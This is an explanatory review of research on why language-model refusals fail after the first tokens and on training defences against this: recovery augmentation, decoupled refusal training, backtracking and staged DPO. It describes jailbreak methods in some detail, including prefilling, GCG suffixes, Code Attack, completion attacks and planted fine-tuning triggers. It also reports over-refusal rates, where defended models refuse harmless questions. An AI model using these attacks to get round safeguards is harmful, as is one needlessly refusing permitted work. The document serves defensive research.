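# Training language models to refuse partway through an answer: recovery examples, decoupled refusal training, backtracking and circuit breakers

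## Why refusals fail after the first words, and Qi et al.'s recovery examples

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and the answer so far. The software then picks a token, adds it to the answer and runs the model again. If somebody else puts tokens into the answer, the model uses them in the next calculation just as it uses its own.

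Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, and it continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Further training turns the base model into an aligned one, which answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests. This stage includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals, and preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training with a learned reward score makes the better ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, without using a reward score.

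In 2024 four research groups reported that models trained this way rarely refuse once they are past the start of an answer, and each group trained models to stop after a harmful answer has begun. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this weakness shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

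If a user asks for a letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving out, an aligned model will very likely begin with "I cannot" and go on to refuse. But suppose the answer already opens with "Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday,". Most text that begins this way goes on to the threat, and hardly any breaks off to decline the task, so the model will continue to the threat too, unless its safety training covered this position in particular.

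In a prefilling attack, the user supplies the first words of the model's answer, called a harmful prefix. Suffix optimisation has a similar effect indirectly. A program, most often GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), searches for a string that makes the model likely to start with a compliant opening when the user appends it to the request. Researchers score such attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer. Defences can cause over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

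### How shallow the training is

Qi and colleagues mostly used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. They paired each instruction with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 whose safety training they had undone. At each token of these answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of an aligned model with those of its base model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. In the letter example, the aligned and base models would assign very different probabilities to "Dear" but similar probabilities to whatever comes after "Friday,".

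Refusals usually open with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned version of Llama-2-7B, began its answers to 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these openings contribute to refusal, Qi and colleagues placed them at the start of answers from the base models, which have had no safety training, and let the models continue.

| Opening placed in the answer | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
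|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Five opening words therefore make an untrained model look nearly as safe as an aligned one. This shows only that safety training could score well by teaching just the opening. We can infer that real training does this from the KL comparison and from attacks that replace the opening with harmful tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer without such tokens, but it did so 42.1% of the time with five already in place and 57.0% with forty.

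The pattern persisted after Llama-2, a 2023 model. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) put 800 queries from six kinds of attack to Llama 3 and counted where refusals occurred. The 8B chat model produced refusal words within its first five tokens in 478 answers and after that point in 2; for the 70B model the counts were 441 and 2. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, still takes the concentration on early tokens as established. It keeps the intervention early rather than trying to deepen the training, and replaces the fragile refusal opening with an explicit decision that governs the rest of the reply.

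### Why training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues blame what the training leaves out. People who write example answers do not write half a threatening letter and then decline to finish it. In RLHF the reward depends on answers that the model itself has written, and once the model reliably opens with "I cannot" it almost never produces a harmful opening, so no penalty reaches whatever it would have written after one. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

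P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make the whole product zero by making only the first factor zero. If the second factor stays at one, anyone who supplies h₁ gets the rest of the answer.

They give this explanation in a few sentences and do not test it separately. Two papers from 2026 try to derive the early concentration mathematically and find different causes.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, treats harm as a running forecast. After *t* tokens the forecast H(t) is the average harm over all the ways in which the model might finish the answer. Each new token moves the forecast or leaves it where it is, and the moves add up to the harm of the finished text. Young then proves that position *t* contributes the following amount to the gradient of expected harm, which is the signal that tells training how to change the model:

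E[ Cov( H(t), ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

This is the covariance between the forecast and the change in the model's weights that would make token yₜ more likely, averaged over the beginnings the model writes. If the forecast stops changing after *k* tokens, the covariance is zero at every later position. Young calls the smallest such *k* the harm horizon. Past it, the model still behaves like the base model, and neither more data nor better optimisation of the same objective will change that.

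A sharp horizon is an idealisation. After forty harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave something short of a fully harmful answer in 43% of Qi and colleagues' cases, so those tokens had not fully determined the outcome. Young proves a graded version, in which the signal at a position is smaller where the forecast changes less on average. The averaging may matter as much as the horizon, because harmful beginnings that the model rarely writes carry almost no weight in it, which is also Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF. The main text consists of proofs, though, and Young does not measure how the forecast changes in an actual model.

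*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on predictability instead. After a request for a letter, a base model gives the opening "I cannot" a low probability, but after "I cannot" it gives "fulfill your request" a high one. The model therefore learns little from the later words of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency, and define it to mean that past some position, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. Under that assumption they prove, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that the training signal at late positions is at most of the order of √ε, and that it stays small over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps.

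Lyu and colleagues' own measurements fall well short of their assumption. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token rose steeply over the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft analogue of the property, which is reasonable because many wordings can continue a sentence equally well. But when ε is 0.5, their bound rules nothing out. The measurements support the direction of the argument but don't establish how strong it is.

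The two derivations are compatible, since a refusal can be both predictable and already decided. Both imply, as Qi and colleagues' explanation does, that adding more ordinary refusals should not teach a model to recover. The training has to put the model in the middle of a harmful answer and reward it for breaking off. Young shows that, in an ideal version of this training, a penalty for failing to refuse after harmful prefixes would raise the log-odds of a refusal word by a fixed amount β. If the base model has a 1% chance of breaking off, a β of 5 raises that to about 60%. If it would almost never break off, the penalty needed becomes very large, which is one of the limitations Young acknowledges.

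### Recovery augmentation

Qi and colleagues had used a simpler method for such training, called recovery augmentation. It starts from triplets (x, h, r) of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after *k* tokens and attach the refusal at the cut. For the letter, the result would read, "Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday, I cannot help you write this letter." The break in the middle of the sentence is deliberate. Ordinary training data contain no such texts, because no human writer would produce them and a model would be unlikely to sample them.

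The training minimises a sum of two terms:

α · E[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

The first term trains the model to predict the refusal *r*, given the request and the harmful prefix. The loss excludes the prefix's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write threats. To preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks, the second term trains it on harmless requests x′ from the Alpaca instruction dataset, with answers y′ that the original model wrote.

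The safety set has only 256 triplets. Most of the requests come from an existing collection of red-teaming data. The refusals come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the harmful answers come from a copy of the same model with its safety training undone. Half the time *k* is 0, which gives a plain refusal, and otherwise *k* is a random number from 1 to 100. With α at 0.2, each batch holds 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, so ten passes over the triplets take 160 updates. Qi and colleagues applied this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat because Meta has not published the data it used to align the model. They consider this worse than including recovery examples in the alignment from the start.

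After the training, the model's divergence from the base model was much higher on the later tokens of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues note that divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so attacks were needed to test whether the model had become safer.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
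| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Code Attack | 82.5% | 53.5% |

GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The large gains in the prefilling rows are the least surprising, because the training examples are prefilling attacks followed by a refusal. GCG is a better test of generalisation, since the training data contained no optimised suffixes. The method reduced GCG's successes by about half on HEx-PHI and about 70% on AdvBench. However, this form of GCG optimises only for a compliant opening. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could target later parts of the answer, and Qi and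 colleagues expect that such attacks may succeed.

Code Attack, which rewrites the request as a programming task, still worked more than half the time. Yuan and colleagues, who ran recovery augmentation as a baseline for their own method, also found that harmful prefixes alone were not enough to defend against it.

The appendices vary the maximum length of the training prefixes. With a maximum of 5 tokens, a 5-token attack succeeded 3.0% of the time and a 40-token attack 41.8%. With a maximum of 25 tokens, the 40-token attack succeeded 15.2% of the time and a 160-token attack 22.7%, compared with 47.9% for the 160-token attack on the original model. With the full 100 tokens, the 160-token attack succeeded 6.7% of the time. The protection therefore extends somewhat beyond the depth of the training and then weakens. The model seems to learn to stop at about the depths it was trained on rather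 than acquire a general rule that it may stop anywhere.

Recovery examples seem to reduce usefulness only slightly. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, while scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most a little over a point, and some rose. Using harmful prefixes in all the safety examples, instead of the standard half, lowered the AlpacaEval score further, to 48.7. None of these six benchmarks measures over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect in a model that has learned to break off mid-sentence.

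Recovery augmentation also gave some protection against a different threat, in which an attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues call the gain slight. Their tables are kinder than that: after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 55.2% where the original model reached 88.9%. A model that complies with every second harmful request is not safe, of course, and a hidden trigger planted through fine-tuning still worked 80.0% of the time, down from 90.9%. The improvement was clearest for harmless fine-tuning, which can erode refusals by accident. Training on a dialogue-summarisation dataset took the original model to 23.4% and the augmented one only to 2.1%. (For deliberate attacks they propose a separate constraint on how far fine-tuning may move the early tokens.)

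Qi et al.'s augmented model was trained on 256 new refusals as well as the harmful prefixes, and the original model on neither, so the refusals alone might explain some of the improvement. Lyu and colleagues later tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in two ways, with plain refusals and with refusals after a harmful prefix. Prefilling attacks on the model trained with plain refusals succeeded 75.3% of the time with 25 prefilled tokens and 84.3% with 100. For the model trained with the prefixes, the rates were 3.8% and 20.9%. This is the best evidence so far for what all three explanations predict, that ordinary refusals do not teach recovery, however many one adds.

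Lyu and colleagues meant the experiment to expose a limit. They also tested the models on refusals with a harmful span inserted partway through. For example, the answer declines to write the letter for a while and then continues with "Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday,". Against the model with plain refusals, this attack succeeded 76.6% to 85.8% of the time, depending on the length of the span. Recovery training lowered the range to 18.4–34.3%, and training on inserted spans lowered it to 2.7–5.9%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that recovery training transfers poorly to the new position. That seems harsh for a reduction of well over half, but recovery training still let through far more attacks than training on inserted spans did. Their version of recovery training also used a fixed prefix of 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues drew the length at random, and this may explain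 part of the weakness at 100 tokens.

### Prefilling since 2024, and the order of the four papers

Anyone running an open-weight model can write the first words of its answer, but users of a model behind a company's interface can do so only if the company allows it. In the first version of their paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Anthropic let users prefill the answers of its Claude models, and that attackers could exploit this. Anthropic advertised the feature at the time, recommending it in *Prefill Claude's response* for controlling the format of an answer or keeping Claude in a role. It has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview onwards reject a request that ends in a partly written answer, while earlier models still accept one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2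 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the newest models reject such requests. Anthropic says that better instruction-following has made most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and does not mention attacks.

Zou and colleagues' paper on circuit breakers and the first version of Qi and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2024, followed by Yuan and colleagues' paper on decoupled refusal training in July and Zhang and colleagues' paper on backtracking in September. In their ICLR 2025 version, Qi and colleagues call the circuit-breaker work concurrent and say it shares their basic idea of training a model to stop even after it has begun to produce harmful content. Qi and colleagues do this through training data, while Zou and colleagues work on the model's internal states. In a later revision of their own paper, Yuan and colleagues call Qi and colleagues' work concurrent. They say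 their work differs because it starts from the position of refusals in the training data and finds that harmful prefixes alone are not enough.

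## Decoupled refusal training: learning to refuse at every position

Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause of shallow refusals in the safety data. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, they point out that the refusals in training examples almost always open with words like "Sorry" or "I cannot", which they call refusal position bias. In such examples, the switch to refusal comes only directly after the request. Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), adds examples where it comes later.

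They expect the bias to do harm in two ways. A model that can refuse only at the start must decide from the request alone, which may not contain enough information. It also never learns how to refuse later, so it tends to finish any harmful answer it begins. Their evidence for the second problem is the count mentioned earlier, in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct refused 441 times within its first five tokens and only twice after that. The count is consistent with their diagnosis, but Young's harm horizon and Lyu and colleagues' autoregressive consistency would also predict the same pattern.

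Code Attack is the paper's example of the first problem. The user sends a half-written program that stores the words of a harmful question in reverse order, and asks the model to complete it. The model writes harmless code for a while, and the question becomes readable only as the program develops. Every word of the question is in the prompt from the beginning, but the model may not have put the words together by the time it produces its first token.

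### One switch per example, or one per token

DeRTa uses the same kind of triplets (x, h, r) as recovery augmentation, and the training minimises a sum of two terms:

−E[ log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] − E[ Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁) ]

The first term, the harmful-prefix term, trains the model to give the safe answer after the first *k* tokens of the harmful one. As in recovery augmentation, the harmful tokens are excluded from the loss. The main difference is that Qi and colleagues capped *k* at 100 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues let it range from zero to the full length of the harmful answer.

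The other term is new, and Yuan and colleagues call it Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO). It is ordinary next-token training in which the correct next token is "sorry" at every position *t* of the harmful answer. Despite the name, it involves no reinforcement learning.

Suppose the harmful answer consists only of "Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday," and each word and comma is one token. If the random cut falls after "here", the two terms train the following continuations:

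| Answer so far | Harmful-prefix term | RTO |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | none | "sorry" |
| Dear | none | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbour | none | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbour, if you are still here | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbour, if you are still here on | none | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday | none | "sorry" |

Counting the rows left out here, RTO gets eleven switches from a text that gives the harmful-prefix term only one. From a 300-token letter it would get 300. This takes almost no extra computation, because a language model already computes a prediction at every position of a training text. RTO teaches only the word that breaks off the answer, so the harmful-prefix term has to teach the model how to continue after it.

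"Every position" is not quite accurate for some of the models. When Yuan and colleagues trained all the weights of their 7B and 8B models, they applied a 95% dropout rate to the "sorry" token, which seems to mean that RTO used about one position in twenty. Those models still improved. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the average attack success rate over five attacks fell from 57.3% to 9.6%. So it may be enough to train on many positions.

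The training requests are openly harmful ones from the BeaverTails dataset, so neither term includes a case in which the request looks harmless and only the answer reveals the harm. A model could therefore do well on this loss by recognising the harmful request and saying "sorry" at any point in the answer, without using what it has already written. If DeRTa works against Code Attack, it does so by generalising beyond its training data.

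### Results on six attacks

The main experiments start from raw Llama-3 and Mistral models, so that earlier safety training doesn't affect the results. The training data combine 60,000 ordinary instructions and answers with 3,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, and a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its safety training undone wrote the harmful ones. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues gave other copies of the raw models standard safety training with 6,000 ordinary refusals, to match the two answers DeRTa uses for each harmful request.

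They attacked the models with 200 harmful questions, or 50 for PAIR and AutoDAN, the two attacks that take the most computation. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite a request until it looks harmless, and AutoDAN evolves a deceptive prompt with a genetic algorithm. JailbreakChat is a set of popular prompts from a website. SelfCipher presents the conversation as being in code and supplies several examples of harmful answers. They also used Code Attack and a completion attack of their own, which strips out the markers separating the user's turn from the model's and turns the request into the opening of a text. For the letter, the opening might be "This is the letter that made my neighbour move out. Dear", which the model then continues.

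Human graders counted an answer as harmful if it gave specific information that someone could use, even if it also contained warnings or refusals. By this measure, DeRTa reduced the average ASR from 70.6% to 8.8% on Llama-3-70B and from 79.1% to 8.7% on Mistral 8x7B. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had already had extensive safety training, the average fell from 34.9% to 2.2%. GCG required too much compute to run on the large models, but DeRTa reduced its success rate from 32.0% to 2.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 50.0% to 16.0% on Mistral-7B.

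Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B with each term of the loss alone to see which one was responsible. They also tried DPO, with the safe answers as preferred and the harmful answers as rejected.

| Attack on Llama-3-70B | Standard training | DPO | Harmful-prefix term only | RTO only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Attack | 86.0% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
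| JailbreakChat | 41.0% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Completion attack | 95.0% | 85.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 74.0% | 64.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 70.6% | 60.9% | 47.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |

Most of the safety improvement comes from RTO. The harmful-prefix term defends well against the completion attack, which resembles its training examples, but it has no effect on Code Attack or PAIR.

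The DPO column shows that seeing harmful answers during training is not enough by itself. DPO used the same harmful answers as DeRTa, yet it barely changed the results of the completion attack and did nothing against Code Attack. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' later proof that DPO's training signal can be weak at late positions. DPO did help against SelfCipher. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because SelfCipher puts harmful answers into the prompt and DPO trains a model to disfavour such text.

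Models trained with DeRTa also refused later in their answers. After standard training, only 20% of the refusals in safe answers came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% after training with either or both of DeRTa's terms. The harmful-prefix term alone was enough to move many refusals past the start, though it did not stop Code Attack. With RTO, refusals often came much later, and 22.3% of answers contained one after the thirtieth token.

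The ablation doesn't show why RTO works so much better. Yuan and colleagues credit the large number of switches. But a loss with hundreds of "sorry" targets per example also pushes the model much harder towards refusing in general, and they did not vary the two separately. An experiment could separate them by giving the harmful-prefix term many random cuts per harmful answer, or by reducing RTO's weight until both terms push equally hard.

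### The comparison with recovery augmentation

Yuan and colleagues also compare DeRTa with several other defences, including recovery augmentation. On Llama-3-70B, recovery augmentation let through 25.0% of completion attacks and 88.0% of Code Attacks, compared with 4.0% and 21.5% for DeRTa. It did far better on the completion attack than the remaining defences. SoFA, which trains a model to rank a developer's safety rules above the user's instructions, let through 91.0% of completion attacks but did better than recovery augmentation on the other five attacks.

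The recovery baseline and the harmful-prefix-only model have identical success rates on all six attacks. The paper doesn't identify them as the same model, but its appendix describes no separate training for the baseline. Six exact matches are very unlikely between different models, so the baseline is almost certainly DeRTa without RTO.

That makes it a fair test of what RTO adds, but not a replication of recovery augmentation as Qi and colleagues designed it. The two set-ups differ in almost every respect:

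| | Qi and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, already aligned | raw Llama-3-70B |
| Safety examples | 256 | 3,000 |
| Share of safety examples in training | one in five | about one in twenty |
| Plain refusals among them | half | almost none |
| Longest harmful prefix | 100 tokens | the whole harmful answer |
| Harmless data | the model's own earlier answers | answers from Evol-Instruct |
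| Grading | GPT-4, top score only | people |

The starting model probably matters most. Qi and colleagues' model could already refuse at the start and only had to learn to do so later, whereas the raw model had to learn both skills from examples that nearly all begin in the middle of a harmful answer. Recovery augmentation reduced Code Attack's success in Qi and colleagues' test, though only to 53.5%, while Yuan and colleagues' baseline showed no improvement. A closer comparison would apply both methods to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but Yuan and colleagues tried only DeRTa on it.

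### Over-refusal and half-finished answers

DeRTa raised over-refusal from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest, which consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program. Yuan and colleagues say DeRTa improves safety without compromising helpfulness, but their helpfulness tests include no such questions. The tests do support the claim for the raw models. On Llama-3-70B, the average over mathematics, general knowledge and AlpacaEval fell from 81.9 to 81.4. The drop was larger on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 89.3 to 87.0.

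A model that refuses nearly two out of three such questions would be hard to use, so Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest examples to the training data and tested on the rest. Over-refusal fell to 18.0%, but the average ASR rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Because the added examples came from the test itself, the result shows that the model can learn to handle this kind of question, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of borderline requests. The standard model's over-refusal rate was 18.8% without any such examples, and might have been much lower with them.

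The repaired model is evidence against the earlier concern that DeRTa's safety comes mostly from refusing anything suspicious. Its over-refusal is back to the standard model's level, but its average ASR is 13.2%, far below the standard model's 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues don't break the 13.2% down by attack, so Code Attack may account for a large part of it.

Using a single stock word as the target may contribute to the over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal*, a 2026 study of safety-training answers, separates the stock refusal from the explanation that follows it. Training on the stock refusals made models rely on superficial cues in a request, and training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety similar. The study does not test DeRTa, but RTO is an extreme case of training on stock refusals, since each example contains hundreds of them and no explanation.

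A refusal partway through can also come too late, since a model that stops after four of five steps has already given away most of the answer. The original grading rules passed answers that were too incomplete to use, even if they contained some harmful steps. Yuan and colleagues therefore graded DeRTa's answers again, counting any harmful step or information as a failure. The average failure rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so in nearly every case the model stopped before writing anything harmful, even when its answer had opened with "Sure, here are the steps".

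DeRTa did better on other tests. On 200 crime-related prompts in each of five languages, the ASR was between 1% and 3%, although the safety training was in English. Changing the sampling settings made little difference to the completion attack or SelfCipher. All the paper's tests used single requests. Yuan and colleagues expected the method to extend to longer conversations but had not verified this. Other researchers later included DeRTa in multi-turn tests.

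### What comes after "sorry"

Because RTO trains the model to say one word, "sorry", an attacker might let the model say it and then steer it back to the harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by starting the model's answer with an apology and a promise to give the harmful information anyway. The model remained safe on every request. However, they tested one fixed sentence rather than searching for the wording most likely to succeed, and they don't claim to have ruled out adaptive attacks. They also didn't test blocking the token "sorry", the simplest countermeasure for someone running the model on their own computer.

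An answer that opens with a refusal can still turn harmful. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models fine-tuned to refuse first and then comply, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern after a different kind of fine-tuning. Tian, Li and colleagues start from Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis, but study how a company can let customers fine-tune a model on data that may be harmful. They trained a coding model on harmful examples, then selected the 32 requests to which it was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal. In 22 of these cases, the answer still went on to harmful content.

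Their defence, SafeHold, adds two objectives to the customer's training. One keeps the model's first-token probabilities on eight harmful prompts close to those of the original model, and the other trains the model to give a complete refusal to the same prompts. Across five models and three tests of harmful coding requests, the average ASR was 95.1% with no defence and 23.1% with SafeHold. When Tian and colleagues trained only the first word of the refusal and kept everything else the same, the average ASR was 61.7%.

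They did not test DeRTa, and SafeHold uses no harmful prefixes. Still, the gap between 61.7% and 23.1% suggests why DeRTa needs its harmful-prefix term, which is the only part of the loss that trains the model on what follows "sorry". In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, adding that term to RTO lowered the average ASR from 14.6% to 8.8%. SafeHold's over-refusal on XSTest was only 2.7%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the undefended models refused 59% of the harmless requests on the same measure, even though they complied with almost every harmful one.

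### Deeper suppression without late refusals

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) changes how DPO uses the data without moving the refusals. Its preference pairs contain ordinary safe and unsafe answers, none of which switches from one to the other. If the position of refusals in the data were the whole problem, this change should not help much.

Before training, Kumar and colleagues have the model answer each request and measure whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe answer in the training pair. Pairs for which the model's answer is already close to the safe one count as easy. Training then runs from easy to hard in three stages, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage. DPO rewards the model for favouring the safe answer more strongly than a fixed reference model does, but the reward levels off as the gap between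 the two models grows. After each stage, the newly trained model therefore becomes the reference, which resets the gap to zero and restores the strength of the training signal.

They tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without built-in refusals. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. In natural logarithms, this means standard DPO made a typical token about 27 times less likely, while the staged version made it about 8,000 times less likely.

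| Prefilling attack | Standard DPO | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Renewing the reference and ordering the pairs gradually both seem to matter. On Qwen3-8B, renewing the reference without ordering the pairs inside each stage reduced the prefilling ASR to 43.0%, and gradual ordering with a fixed reference reduced it to 44.6%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero throughout, far lower than DeRTa's before its repair.

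These results suggest that refusal position bias isn't a complete explanation, since safety training became deeper while the refusals stayed at the start. Late refusals may still be necessary, because lowering the probability of particular harmful words is not the same as teaching a model to stop, and prefilling still succeeded 15% to 29% of the time. Recovery augmentation had brought that below 5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though the model, prefixes and judge were different. Nobody has yet reported combining staged training with RTO. Doing so might show whether a model that already gives harmful continuations low probability needs fewer "sorry" targets, and so refuses fewer harmless questions.

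## Backtracking: a token that withdraws the answer

A model trained with recovery augmentation or DeRTa can break off a threatening letter, but the user keeps the lines it wrote before the refusal. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University gave models a way to withdraw those lines. They argue that safety training cannot cover every form a harmful request might take. Other researchers had already bypassed GPT-4's safety training with requests in Zulu or in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect models always to produce some harmful text. They hypothesise that a model can judge a partly written answer more easily than it can prevent every bad one.

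Backtracking adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. If asked for a letter threatening a neighbour, the model might write "Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday,", then the reset token, then "I can't help you threaten your neighbour." The provider's software deletes everything up to and including the reset token, so the user receives only the refusal. The deleted words stay in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help make that answer safer. Xu and colleagues' course-correction, also from 2024, uses preference training, as backtracking does, but the correction follows the harmful text instead of replacing it, as in recovery augmentation.

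### Training the reset

Backtracking uses the same kind of triplets (x, h, r) as the earlier methods. In the supervised stage, Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, checks random prefixes of the harmful answer until it finds an unsafe one. The model should reset as soon as the answer becomes harmful, but a prefix with nothing harmful in it would give it no reason to. The training then minimises a sum of two terms:

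−E[ log P(reset, r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] − E[ log P(r | x) ]

The first term trains the model to write the reset token and a safe answer after the unsafe prefix, and the second trains it to give the safe answer straight away. The loss again excludes the harmful tokens. Apart from the reset token and how the prefix is chosen, this method is very close to recovery augmentation.

A second stage uses DPO to teach the model when to reset and when not to:

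| Answer so far | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful prefix, reset token, safe answer | the full harmful answer |
| safe | the full safe answer | safe prefix, reset token, harmful answer |

The two answers in each pair begin with the same words. DPO compares the answers by subtraction, so the shared words cancel out and the training signal comes only from what follows them. That signal favours resetting if the beginning was harmful and carrying on if it was safe.

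Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 ordinary ones. They trained comparison models on the same data without resets and gave all the models 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections.

| Training | Llama, unsafe answers | Llama, resets | Gemma, unsafe answers | Gemma, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no reset token | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
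| Supervised, with reset token | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Both stages, no reset token | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Both stages, with reset token | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The supervised stage has little effect because the models hardly ever use the token afterwards. They have learned it, though, since the supervised Llama model reset 66.7% of the time when an attacker prefilled the answer. It rarely reset when it had begun the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why preference training changes this so much. The reason may be that the supervised examples only show the model a reset, while the preference pairs directly compare the reset with the harmful text that would otherwise come next.

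The paper's abstract reports that Llama's rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, and calls the model four times safer. The ICLR 2025 version repeats this, but the results tables in both versions list the Llama baseline as 5.2%. The only 6.1% in those tables is Gemma's rate with backtracking, so the abstract's figure is probably a mistake. With the 5.2% baseline, Llama's improvement is about three and a half times.

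Llama Guard 2 also graded the answers. Since it had already filtered the safety data and picked the unsafe prefixes, the models may partly have learned to write answers that this classifier rates as safe, and the gain might be smaller with another judge. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness scored out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 with backtracking and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

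### Needless resets and their cost

Llama reset on half the prompts, although the comparison model gave harmful answers to only about one in twenty. Most of the resets must therefore have withdrawn answers that were already safe. In one of the paper's examples, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, withdraws the refusal, and declines again at greater length. The preference pairs do little to discourage this, because the rejected answer in the second kind of pair always ends in harm, so the training never penalises a model for replacing one safe answer with another. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would penalise this but left it out for simplicity.

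On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test the models on XSTest or anything like it, where needless resets seem most likely.

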